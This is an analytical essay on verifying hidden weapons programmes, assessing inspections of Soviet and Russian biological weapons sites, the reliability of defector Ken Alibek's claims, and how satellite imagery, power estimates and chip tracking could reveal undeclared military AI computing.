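The visits to Russia in 1993 and 1994 were better inspections than those of 1991. The visitors gave only about 24 hours' notice, though they sometimes announced a Monday visit on the Friday before to allow for travel. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they found evidence of weapons work since 1975, including large production areas in buildings strengthened against attack, and space for lines to fill weapons. These features are harder to explain as civilian than a test chamber is, because a pesticide factory has no use for them. The visitors may again have had an insider's help,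 since Alibek had worked at Berdsk and Omutninsk and was by then in the United States.

Russian officials limited what the teams could see by defining the sites narrowly. Berdsk and Omutninsk each shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors wanted to examine. The Russians insisted on legal boundaries, so another organisation's building counted as a separate site. The visitors could enter it only by giving up one of the four sites they were allowed.

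The Russian visits caused trouble in the West as well. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the inspectors in. One of the two Pfizer sites they visited was an Indiana plant that the government had equipped to make anthrax during the Second World War, and they found only remains from the 1940s. At Liverpool they suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax, but the company had only packaged vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. Kelly thinks neither visit to Pfizer was likely to endanger its secrets, but the American drug industry was still alarmed about the visits eight years later.

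Talks in London and Moscow in 1994 did not produce rules for visiting military laboratories. In 1999 the minister Tony Lloyd told the UK Parliament that officials had visited four Russian sites under the agreement, the last of them in January 1994. Leitenberg says that Russian negotiators "ran these negotiations into the ground" until they ended in 1996. He says Yeltsin had lost interest long before, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton.

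Russia was mainly responsible for the failure, but the principle of reciprocity contributed to it. Russia had many more suspicious sites than the other two countries, so in an equal exchange the Russians would have run out of sensible places to inspect. Each further visit to Russia also risked another quarrel with a Western company.

Kelly still considered the process a significant achievement because it provided evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975 to 1991. The process did not establish what Russia was doing afterwards. Western governments eventually learned more about the civilian sites, the former Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry institutes, by paying to convert them. The American and European aid programmes gave outsiders regular access, and Leitenberg is satisfied that the sites then did legitimate work.

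### The laboratories nobody has inspected

The Defence Ministry did not accept such help at its three main biological laboratories, in Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk). No foreign inspector has entered them. Meselson's team investigated the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk without entering the compound that released the anthrax.

Russia has also withdrawn much of what Yeltsin conceded. Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became president, officials began to claim that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive. But by 1995, while Yeltsin was still in office, Russian diplomats were already denying that the Soviet Union or Russia had ever had biological weapons, according to the Dossier Center's 2026 investigation *Ужасы нашего городка* ("Horrors of Our Little Town").

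In its April 2025 compliance report, the US State Department (2025) asserts that Russia currently has an offensive biological weapons programme. It judges that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can produce and use such weapons for a range of military purposes. American and Russian officials did not discuss the matter in 2024.

In the same document, American officials accuse China and Iran less firmly. They say that China's research "raises concerns" and that Iran has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research, but they state as fact that Russia and North Korea have programmes. This suggests they have stronger evidence on Russia, which they may be keeping secret.

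The evidence they published is mostly about secrecy. Russia has never declared its military sites in the annual returns that members of the Convention exchange, and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. This is good evidence that Russia is hiding its past, but weaker evidence of what it is doing today. Some of the text is also old. The officials describe the sites as closed "nearly 30 years" after Yeltsin's 1992 decree, but they published this more than 32 years after the decree.

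### Sergiyev Posad from above

The most specific recent evidence in the American report is the renovation of the military institute at Sergiyev Posad, which once developed weapons from viruses. Commercial satellites have photographed the work. In the Washington Post investigation *Satellite images show major expansion at Russian site with secret bioweapons past*, Warrick and Ley (2024) found that construction at the site, which had been quiet for decades, began a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research group, repeats their count of ten new buildings with more than 250,000 square feet of space.

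The images show dozens of air-handling units on the roofs, layouts that would suit separate sealed laboratories, underground structures, extra security and what looks like a power plant. Warrick and Ley report that together these signs indicate a laboratory for very dangerous microbes. Any one of them alone could belong to a hospital or a computer centre.

Satellites can therefore show where Russia is building, how much, when it started and probably what class of laboratory it wants. This is an improvement on the 1980s, when analysts could not tell that Biopreparat's factories contained such laboratories. But satellite images cannot show which microbes are inside a building or what the staff intend to do with them. The institute's head has called it part of Russia's "biological defense system", according to a report by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that The Geopost republished. A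 defensive laboratory would need the same ventilation, walls and guards.

The official explanation is harder to believe because of the site's history and because Biopreparat invented a biodefence plant in 1988 to explain its own sealed rooms, but neither is evidence about the new buildings. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, concludes only that Russia should be more open about the site.

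A newer case shows how little evidence there may be. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence described a secret laboratory on an island in a reservoir north-west of Moscow, and suggested that failed experiments there might have caused an outbreak of cattle disease. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, warned that the claims rested on Ukraine's word alone. In September RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* linked the island to an institute accused of weapons work. Its Russian-language version, Radio Svoboda's *Биологи в военной форме. Кто изучает вирусы на секретном острове*, says the centre was built between 2021 and 2025 and has a military officer in charge. That supports the claim of a military connection, but not the claims about weapons or the cattle disease.

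Leaked documents have revealed more about Yekaterinburg than photographs could. The Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group in exile, counted at least 102 researchers there and traced a new laboratory that cost more than 214 million roubles. It found that the institute had bought some of its Western equipment through front companies or in the name of civilian bodies, including a medical university. A biologist who read the papers thought most of the work looked standard, but could not see why a secret military laboratory needed to make substances that dozens of civilian institutes already produced. Another scientist who knows the Russian programme told the group that such research is often very hard, and sometimes impossible, to distinguish from ordinary science. He or she added that a small team can do it without any outward sign.

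## What Alibek added, and which of his claims held up

Ken Alibek had run a weapons factory and then helped run Biopreparat, so he could describe how the programme planned, produced and hid its weapons across dozens of sites. Pasechnik had known much of this only from colleagues. Alibek's evidence is strongest on work he did or ordered himself. He knew much less about the army's missiles, China, and Russia after he left, though he made striking claims about all three.

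### A deputy's view

Pasechnik was a civilian physicist who directed one institute. Alibek trained as an army doctor and moved from site to site until 1983, when he took over the reserve plant at Stepnogorsk. Biopreparat brought him to Moscow in 1987 and made him first deputy director the next spring, at 38. Alibek and Handelman write that in Moscow he approved research grants and promotions, read secret reports on foreign programmes twice a month and went to weekly meetings in places such as army headquarters and the Kremlin.

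He also led the effort to hide the programme from the British and American experts who visited in January 1991, and he was one of their hosts. His staff had invented the hosts' false explanations, so he could identify them.

Journalists and publishers exaggerated Alibek's position. RFE/RL (1998) called him second-in-command of the Soviet programme from 1975 to 1991, but in 1975 he was a newly commissioned junior lieutenant. The title page of his memoir describes him as "the man who ran it", but he was Yury Kalinin's deputy. Zilinskas points out that Biopreparat's managers were not cleared for decisions at the top, so Alibek's claims about the Politburo and the General Staff need separate support.

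### The American programme that did not exist

Alibek spent most of his career believing that the United States was also secretly making biological weapons. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged that belief in Moscow through their double agent. According to Leitenberg, they had been misleading Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research since 1965, and the rest of the government did not know about the messages they sent after Nixon's announcement. The CIA and the National Security Council found out early in 1971, and the messages stopped within months.

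Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the programme, but its effect is uncertain. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes them as saying it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Leitenberg later found that it did not affect the decision to violate the Convention. These claims could both be true if the messages persuaded Soviet officials to make more anthrax but not to start cheating.

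The double agent can't have been the main reason Alibek believed the Americans were cheating, since the messages stopped four years before he received his commission. A KGB officer had told him in 1975 that they were cheating, and he knew from press reports and congressional hearings that many prominent Americans suspected their own government of it.

Alibek changed his mind when he toured four American sites in December 1991. Before the team left Moscow, a military intelligence officer showed them satellite photographs and pointed out a round building at Fort Detrick that looked like a test chamber, and signs that someone had been moving "weapons containers" at Pine Bluff.

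The team insisted on seeing the round building. It held a heap of greyish powder, which their hosts said was salt for icy roads. The Soviet colonel in charge put some on his tongue and agreed that it was salt. One officer climbed on to a laboratory bench in another building at Fort Detrick and began removing ceiling tiles. Another stopped the bus in Arkansas and climbed a water tower.

American analysts had looked at photographs of real weapons factories and taken them for ordinary industry. Soviet analysts made the opposite mistake with a salt store, which they took for a weapons laboratory because they already believed there was one to find.

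Alibek found other evidence more persuasive. Some buildings at Dugway resembled part of his old plant at Stepnogorsk, with thick walls for storing explosives and small rooms for putting on protective suits. But the doors were rusty, and there were no animals or cages. At Pine Bluff he picked up a notebook from a dusty floor and saw that the entries dated from 1973. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in the Soviet Union by his count.

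Finding four sites disused did not rule out a fifth that was working. Alibek accepted this, but he said in Frontline's interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that Soviet intelligence had no information about any others. The Soviet Union had chosen the sites it found most suspicious, so finding them disused was a good reason to stop believing in an American programme.

Alibek's superiors wanted the team to find evidence of American weapons. In the memoir, Kalinin tells one member to bring back such evidence whatever he sees. In the Frontline interview, Alibek attributed a similar order to General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the 15th Directorate, who supposedly threatened to dismiss any of his officers who found nothing. Both men may have said these things, but not to Alibek himself.

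### Resignation and flight

Alibek reported that the United States had no offensive programme. By his account, Kalinin and a colleague then gave the team's ten-page report a summary that claimed the opposite, and the 15th Directorate used the summary to argue that Russia should continue its own research. Alibek left the army on 13 January 1992 and resigned from Biopreparat soon afterwards. Kalinin threw the resignation letter back at him and called him a traitor.

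Alibek took a job in Moscow with a Kazakh bank, and soon had reason to think someone was watching him. A policeman often stood outside his building and noted when he came and went. One day, after he hung up his office phone, the business partner he had been calling heard the whole meeting that followed.

In June 1992 Kazakhstan's new defence ministry invited Alibek to an interview. He hoped to organise the army's health service. Alibek and Handelman write that a deputy minister instead showed him a draft agreement to run Stepnogorsk jointly with Biopreparat, and another official offered to make him a major general in charge of a "medical-biological directorate". Alibek took this to mean weapons work and refused. He assumed that Kalinin was behind the offer, but the only evidence he gives is the draft agreement.

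During the American tour, Alibek had asked Lisa Bronson, a Pentagon official, whether someone with his experience could find work in the United States. In the summer of 1992, a Russian businesswoman living in New York took Bronson a message from him. When he visited New York that September, the businesswoman told him American officials would arrange paid work as a consultant in biological defence. They wanted him to stay then, in case he could not leave Russia again, but he went home to fetch his wife and three children.

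The day before the family left Moscow, a KGB captain telephoned Alibek and asked him to come in for a talk. Alibek said he was going on holiday and would be back in about two weeks. The family flew to Almaty to say goodbye to his parents, returned to Moscow for one night so they would seem to be coming home, and left the country the next morning. He has kept the rest of the route secret to protect the officials who helped him.

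### A year of questions

For most of Alibek's first year in the United States, intelligence officers and officials from the departments of Defense, State and Agriculture questioned him on weekday mornings in an office in Virginia. They asked which stocks and factories Russia had destroyed, and showed less interest in what the weapons could do. "We're only interested in what you know," one of them told him, "not what you think could happen." Alibek found this frustrating, but it was a sensible rule, and his later public statements would have been more reliable if he had followed it.

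About two months after the sessions began, the government brought in Bill Patrick, who had developed biological weapons at Fort Detrick until 1969. NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors* describes their conversations as clandestine meetings. Patrick had worked on many of the same technical problems, so he could judge whether Alibek's answers made sense, which an intelligence officer could not. Alibek remembers Patrick burying his head in his hands as he listened. That suggests Patrick believed him, although this is Alibek's own account.

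The formal debriefing sessions ended in 1993, and the American government did not publicise the defection. Alibek first spoke to the American press and television under his own name in February 1998, more than five years after he arrived. The transcripts are still secret, so outsiders can't check whether his public claims went further than what he had said in the debriefing.

### Production, command and stocks

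Pasechnik had shown that Biopreparat developed weapons. Alibek could explain how the Soviet Union meant to produce them, because he had commanded one of the factories. *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (Alibek 1998), his statement to a committee of Congress, put the programme's total capacity at many hundreds of tons a year. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight reserve plants, which together could have made thousands of tons within a year of an order, so on this point, at least, Alibek does not seem to have exaggerated.

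Alibek also described the government bodies that gave Biopreparat its work. The Military Industrial Commission had a separate directorate for biological weapons, which set out nearly three hundred projects in the last five-year plan and monitored them until the products were ready for the Ministry of Defence. Biopreparat's managers called the ministry "the Customer". Alibek dealt with these bodies every week, so he was a good witness to how they worked, though not to why the Politburo had wanted the weapons.

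Alibek's figures for stocks are less well supported. They concern army sites, none of which he had run. He told Frontline that the army kept about 20 tons of plague at Kirov and about 20 tons of smallpox at Zagorsk, and had made hundreds of tons of anthrax at Sverdlovsk. When asked for a total, he said nobody had calculated it that way and offered "dozens or even hundreds of tons".

The smallpox figure is open to doubt because no outsider has ever inspected the Zagorsk site or published its records. Leitenberg accepts that the Soviet stockpile still included viruses in 1990, but does not confirm the amount. Some experts whom the biologist Max Perutz consulted for The New York Review of Books thought the figure "improbably high", because a much smaller amount would have been enough. This is a weak objection, since both superpowers built far more nuclear warheads than they could have needed.

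Alibek also gave inconsistent dates for the destruction of the stocks. He told Frontline that the Soviet Union destroyed them at the end of the 1980s, but he told Congress that they were destroyed as part of the cuts that followed Yeltsin's 1992 decree. The Politburo papers fit the earlier date better, because they suggest that destruction began late in 1989.

### The missing filter at Sverdlovsk

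Alibek gave the best-known explanation of how anthrax escaped in 1979. In PBS's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said workers removed a filter from an exhaust system on a Friday night and did not put it back before the next shift started the machinery. He thought the leak lasted an hour and a half at most.

Alibek was not there and had heard the story from a colleague. In a 2001 exchange of letters with Perutz, Guillemin showed that Alibek's date was wrong. Her team had dated the release to the afternoon of Monday 2 April. On the night Alibek gave, Friday 30 March, the wind was blowing in the opposite direction, and more than a dozen of the victims were nowhere near the affected neighbourhood. She accepted that a missing filter could have caused the leak, but said her team had no reliable evidence about the cause.

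Guillemin had shown Alibek her team's evidence in July 1998, but he still used the wrong date, a Friday, in the book he published the next year. She thought this cast doubt on his reliability in general and blamed his Soviet background. Blaming his background goes too far, because plenty of people who never lived in a dictatorship hold on to a good story. A wrong date in a second-hand story would matter little by itself, but this one shows that he could repeat hearsay with complete confidence after seeing strong evidence against it.

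Alibek was just as confident about what Western intelligence had believed. He told PBS that the American and British agencies had been "100% convinced" of the Soviet programme and that a few sceptical scientists had held them back. The declassified American papers show that the agencies disagreed among themselves, and Alibek had no way of knowing what they believed at the time.

### What visitors found at Stepnogorsk

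Stepnogorsk was the best place to check Alibek's first-hand claims. He had run the plant there for several years, and after 1991 it was in independent Kazakhstan, where the Russian army could not keep foreigners out. American officials began visiting in the mid-1990s. They found fermenters several storeys high, and bunkers and other buildings that a pesticide factory would not have needed. In 1998 Kazakhstan agreed to dismantle the plant in return for millions of dollars from the United States.

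The visits confirmed that the Soviet Union had built a large weapons factory inside a civilian enterprise, as Alibek had said. They also made his general description of the reserve plants more believable, because the other plants belonged to the same organisation. But visitors could not learn from an idle factory how much the army had stored elsewhere, or what kind of missile or aircraft would have carried the product.

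### The main claims compared

| Claim | Did he know it first-hand? | Support | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepnogorsk was a reserve weapons plant | Yes, he ran it | American visitors found the plant | No serious challenge |
| Intercontinental missiles carried biological warheads | Only in part: he attended a planning meeting in 1988 | Christopher Davis also says they existed | Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no evidence of them |
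| The army stored about 20 tons of smallpox | Probably not | He helped to hide smallpox research; Leitenberg accepts that there were stocks of viruses | Some experts think the figure too high, and nobody has inspected the site |
| Scientists combined smallpox with another virus | He approved the project but did not see the result | Other evidence of years of work on combined viruses | He gave two different accounts of the result |
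| Offensive work continued after 1992 | No, he had resigned | Closed military laboratories and suggestive publications | Russia denies it, and the published work has peaceful uses |
| A missing filter caused the Sverdlovsk leak on a Friday night | No, a colleague told him | The source was the military site | Guillemin and Perutz: the Friday date is impossible |
| A weapons laboratory in China had an accident | No, he read intelligence reports | Satellite photographs and two epidemics | Nobody has produced direct evidence of an accident |

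### Warheads for the SS-18

The dispute about missiles matters because it affects whom the Soviet Union could have attacked. Leitenberg accepts only two ways of delivering the weapons, sprayers on medium bombers and cluster bombs. Neither could have reached the United States, apart from Alaska. He therefore thinks the targets were China, Europe and NATO's forces there, but if Alibek is right, they also included New York.

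Alibek's evidence comes mainly from a meeting late in the winter of 1988. General Vladimir Lebedinsky, who commanded the 15th Directorate, called him to army headquarters and introduced three colonels from the General Staff. Lebedinsky said that someone at the highest level had decided to arm the SS-18, a missile that carried ten nuclear warheads, with disease agents. The colonels wanted to know how quickly Biopreparat could supply enough anthrax, and Alibek estimated ten to fourteen days. They did not name any cities, and he never saw them again, but he says that New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Chicago came up at later meetings.

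By 1998 this claim had grown much larger. IRE, an association of investigative journalists, summarises an ABC television programme in which Alibek described missile warheads containing four diseases. According to the summary, these were aimed at most large American cities until about 1995. Alibek could not have known that, because he left Biopreparat in 1992, and by his own account the stocks were gone even earlier. The summary may have garbled what he said. CBS News' *Defector* reports a more careful version, in which the Soviet Union had the agents ready to launch by missile in the 1980s if a world war began.

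Leitenberg and Zilinskas reject even that. In a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, they write that no system for delivering biological bomblets by SS-18 "was ever completed" and that nobody ever tested one. They state this firmly, although the Russian archives on the subject are closed.

Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, praised their history but doubted this part of it. He found it hard to believe that such a massive programme had produced so few kinds of weapon, and noted that most of the people interviewed for it were laboratory scientists and their managers. If Biopreparat's managers were not cleared for the General Staff's plans, Alibek's claim is weaker, but his former colleagues might also never have heard of a warhead that did exist.

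Davis, who helped to question Pasechnik for British intelligence, has also said that such warheads existed. He may have seen secret evidence, but if he relied on the defectors' accounts, he is not an independent source.

Alibek's account of the meeting itself is easy to believe, because it is detailed and does not make him look good. He says that he never gave a moment's thought to the millions of people the plan would have killed. He also says that nobody had considered the SS-18 for this purpose before. If the plan was new in 1988, it could well have been unfinished when the government began destroying its stocks late in 1989. Most likely, Soviet officers were planning a biological warhead for the SS-18 but never completed one.

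This reading does not cover Alibek's second claim, that by the 1970s the Soviet Union had adapted older single-warhead missiles to carry disease agents. He doesn't explain how he knew this, and he admits that Biopreparat paid little attention to how the army would deliver its weapons.

### Combined viruses

In February 1989 the head of Vector, Biopreparat's virus centre, introduced Alibek to Sergei Netyosov, a young virologist who believed he could make a chimera virus, which contains genetic material from two or more organisms. Alibek promoted Netyosov and gave the project 100,000 roubles. The aim was to make a form of smallpox that would also cause a second disease.

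Alibek therefore knew of the intention first-hand, but his accounts of the outcome conflict. In May 1998 he told Congress that scientists had created a combined strain of smallpox in the late 1980s. In his memoir, published a year later, he wrote that Netyosov had succeeded only with a harmless relative of smallpox, in the spring of 1990, and had then begun similar work on smallpox itself. Alibek wrote that he lost track of that work because he was busy preparing for foreign inspectors. The later version is more cautious and more detailed, so it is probably more reliable.

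He also warned that Russian scientists might combine smallpox with Ebola. He based this partly on articles the same team had published since he left, and admitted he had no way of knowing whether they had done it. Peter Jahrling, an American army virologist who attended some of the debriefings, called the idea "sheer fantasy". Others asked why anyone would bother, when each disease was deadly enough by itself. Alibek replied that weapons designers had never stopped at what was sufficient, and gave the hydrogen bomb as an example.

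Alibek was right that Soviet scientists were trying to create a viral chimera, but there is no good evidence that they finished a weapon. The Federation of American Scientists, summarising the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports that the scientists spent years on the work. Leitenberg also found that in 1990 the Soviet stockpile still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified.

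### Russia after 1992

Alibek told RFE/RL in 1998 that Russia was still studying, developing and producing biological weapons under cover of defensive research. But two months later he told Congress that he could not be completely certain of the Russian government's intentions and could not substantiate the Russian press reports he was quoting. In the Frontline interview he said, within two sentences, that Russia kept its military laboratories closed because it was doing biological weapons work there, and that nobody could know what those laboratories were capable of without seeing them.

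Alibek's best argument concerns smallpox. He had helped to design a plan for hiding Vector's smallpox work, so he recognised the pattern when Russia followed the same steps. In 1994 Russia moved its legal stock of the virus to Vector, as the plan had proposed, and Vector's scientists then published the kind of research it had called for.

The pattern is still not proof. Vector was a well-equipped virus laboratory and so a reasonable place to keep a dangerous virus. Scientists could defend each of the published studies as vaccine work. Alibek's American questioners told him that he could not infer Russia's intentions from the kind of research it was doing. Alibek himself used the term "dark zones" for work whose results could serve either attack or defence.

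He also noted that the commanders of the three main military laboratories had all become generals between 1992 and 1994, and that Kalinin still held his military rank in 1998. This suggests that the Russian government valued these men, though possibly for defensive work.

American officials now assert that Russia has an offensive programme, which is close to what Alibek said in 1998. They may have good secret evidence for it. Alibek had none from inside Russia after 1992, so if he was right, he had made a well-informed guess.

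### China and Afghanistan

Alibek's weakest major claim is about an accident in China. Soviet satellites had photographed what looked like a large fermenting plant and a high-security laboratory near China's nuclear test site in the north-west of the country (the memoir mistakenly says "northeastern"). Other intelligence sources reported two epidemics of haemorrhagic fever there in the late 1980s, in an area where nobody had recorded such diseases before. Alibek read reports in Moscow in which Soviet analysts concluded that a weapons laboratory had had an accident.

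Sverdlovsk had shown that an unexplained epidemic near a suspicious building deserves attention. Investigators there had the victims' addresses, tissue samples and weather records, but for China Alibek had only the conclusion of the intelligence services. The same services had mistaken a salt store for a test chamber.

Alibek also came to believe that the Soviet army had used glanders, a disease of horses that can infect people, against guerrillas in Afghanistan between 1982 and 1984. A senior officer in the 15th Directorate had mentioned it in passing. When Alibek repeated this in a debriefing, an American intelligence official looked startled and said there had been reports of unexplained outbreaks among the guerrillas. Those reports make the story worth investigating but don't confirm it, because disease is common among fighters living rough in the mountains.

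### His incentives, and the case for believing him

Alibek had reasons to make the threat sound serious, including a book to sell. American officials had promised him work in biological defence before he defected. By May 1998 he was a programme manager at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a large research contractor, and by autumn 1999 he was chief scientist at a company called Hadron. In his testimony that year, he criticised the army's reliance on vaccines and urged Congress to spend more on treatments that would work against many diseases. That may have been good advice, but companies like his could expect to benefit if Congress took it.

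A reviewer of Richard Preston's *The Demon in the Freezer* in The Independent thought it "just possible" that both defectors had embroidered what they knew to please their new masters. This does not fit well with Alibek's account of the debriefing, in which his questioners mostly wanted to hear that the programme was shrinking and he kept telling them that it was still dangerous. Later, officials warned him not to speak too bluntly about Russia. If he exaggerated, he more likely did it for the public, or because he had come to believe what he was saying.

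He also says he put off approaches from people connected with South Korea, France and Israel, including one who promised him a lot of money. If so, he was not simply selling his knowledge to whoever would pay.

American officials found Alibek highly believable on what he knew directly. This included Stepnogorsk, the cover-up and the orders he signed himself, but not the Chinese epidemics or Russian research in 1998.

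Perutz had heard doubts about Alibek's truthfulness, so he checked whether Alibek had inflated the size of the Soviet programme. In their exchange, he and Guillemin disagreed about how much Alibek's mistakes mattered. Perutz reported that British officials who knew the subject had told him the programme was even larger than Alibek described. This is useful support for Alibek's account of its scale, because the British could draw on Pasechnik's evidence and their own visits. It does not support his claims about the missiles, because Pasechnik had no access to war plans and the visitors never entered an army site.

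## What technical monitoring can show about hidden military AI work

Large AI sites leave much stronger signatures than Biopreparat's factories did, so analysts can estimate how much computing power a country has and where much of it is. They are far less likely to be able to tell whether an army is using it.

### What a state might hide

A state might want to conceal three quite different things:

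- **A large training run.** Training is the computing that produces a new AI model by adjusting it to fit enormous amounts of data. For a leading model it occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.
- **A military version of a civilian model.** Engineers might retrain a commercial model on intelligence reports, or connect it to a weapon. This usually takes a small fraction of the original computing, and the result is a file that anyone with access can copy.
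- **An undeclared data centre.** This is a large physical object, whatever the chips inside it are doing.

Instruments can detect data centres most easily and have the most trouble detecting models adapted for military use, though these models may matter most to an army.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results of Xi Jinping's visit to the United States on 23–25 September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The list includes no limit on the AI that either country may build or use.

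Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported during the visit that the first session of the dialogue had just taken place. President Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time. He and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes much the same disagreement there.

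On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing its route, whereas a rule about major actions might cover only the order to attack. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

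So there is no binding limit on military AI between the two countries. Even if they wrote Bessent's version into a treaty, outsiders would find compliance very hard to check, because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval can have the same hardware as one that does not.

Researchers who study verification have had to work with imaginary agreements. The most detailed is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people, rather than to restrain armies, and they admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. But their numbers give an idea of what inspectors might have to find. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require inspectors to approve and monitor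 runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

### Satellite images and heat

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst can recognise in commercial images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Cooling towers have clusters of large round fans. Backup generators appear as rows of thin rectangles without fans, and electrical substations as grey lots full of thin steel frames. A huge building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

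Images are particularly useful for checking builders' claims about their progress. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month shows bare ground where part of the foundations should have been, and the steel still looked unfinished in August. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show how many rows of equipment a hall will hold.

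Analysts can also estimate how much power a site can use by counting its cooling units. For Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, this method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. Colossus has about 200,000 chips, so the published figure works out to 1,500 watts per chip. Someone who knew that ratio but had only the images could have put the number of chips anywhere between about 130,000 and 330,000.

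The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Colossus estimate suggests that they were too pessimistic about power but right about the chips, because cameras cannot see through a roof.

Images are also much better for following a known site than for discovering a new one. The Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to finding unknown data centres or to tracking work once construction ends. The visual patterns it describes appear at sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and smaller data centres may occupy ordinary city buildings.

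### Measuring Horinger from outside

The Chinese technology company Huawei has an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has followed the site's construction through overhead imagery. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much observers can learn from small details.

In June 2025 the fans on the first building's cooling towers left coloured smears in a satellite image. The camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so the smears meant that the fans were turning and the building was in use. In March 2026 there was water vapour above that building's towers but none above Building 4, where a crane was still standing. By May Building 4's fans were turning too, and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August. The analysts could tell AI computing from ordinary computing because two of the site's three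 zones have the heavy cooling that AI chips need and the northern zone does not.

Epoch AI estimates from this evidence that Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, and a total cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

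This is far more than the Defense Intelligence Agency could publish about any Biopreparat factory in 1986. But Huawei was not hiding Horinger. Builders began clearing the land after an official ceremony, and the estimate also relies on company disclosures, a local government notice and public information about which chips Huawei could get. The analysts had to infer the type of chip because it isn't visible in the images. Horinger is good evidence that outsiders can measure a large site once they know about it, but not that they would have found a secret one.

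### How much power 100,000 chips need

Figures for the same site make it possible to estimate how much power a large AI system draws from the grid. Epoch AI expects Building 6, one of the later buildings there, to add 135 megawatts when it starts operating in early 2028. The building reportedly has room for 100,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch AI assumes about 76 per cent of that space will be filled.

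1. **Power per chip.** 135 megawatts divided by 76,000 chips is about 1,780 watts each. This includes each chip's share of the surrounding computers and cables.
2. **Power for the computers.** 100,000 chips at 1,780 watts draw 178 megawatts.
3. **Overhead.** Cooling and electrical losses add to this. If they add a fifth, a reasonable assumption for a modern site, the total is about 213 megawatts.

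The Colossus figure of 1,500 watts per chip gives a lower estimate of 150 megawatts. The true figure depends on the chips and the climate, but 150 to 215 megawatts is a fair estimate.

Aluminium smelters are among the most power-hungry and conspicuous factories. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so 213 megawatts running all year would produce around 130,000 tonnes, the output of a small smelter. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, reports that the largest, with more than 100,000 chips, use as much power as a medium-sized city.

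A load like that requires substations, transmission lines or generators. In Memphis the local utility had published the capacities of two substations at Colossus, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third looked about the same size as the larger one, so an analyst could infer another 150 megawatts, which the utility later confirmed. Gas turbines at the site supplied more power. Photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35 of them, while xAI had been offered permits for 15.

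A foreign government would not have the Memphis utility's help, so it would have to estimate the electrical load from the equipment. The load alone would not distinguish a data centre from a smelter. The cooling towers would help distinguish them, but neither the power nor the cooling would reveal whose work the chips were doing.

Changes in power use might reveal a little more, since different kinds of computing use electricity in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors would probably find it difficult to identify the work from power readings if a well-resourced state tried to disguise it. They are more hopeful if inspectors could see the code for a while and learn the power pattern of each kind of work.

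### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so there are few places to watch. Engineers are also getting better at spreading one training run across several data centres, so the size of any single building is becoming less informative.

Outsiders already publish estimates of chip production. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated Huawei's shipments of Ascend chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Analysts can also estimate production from the supply of components. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which China finds hard to obtain. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

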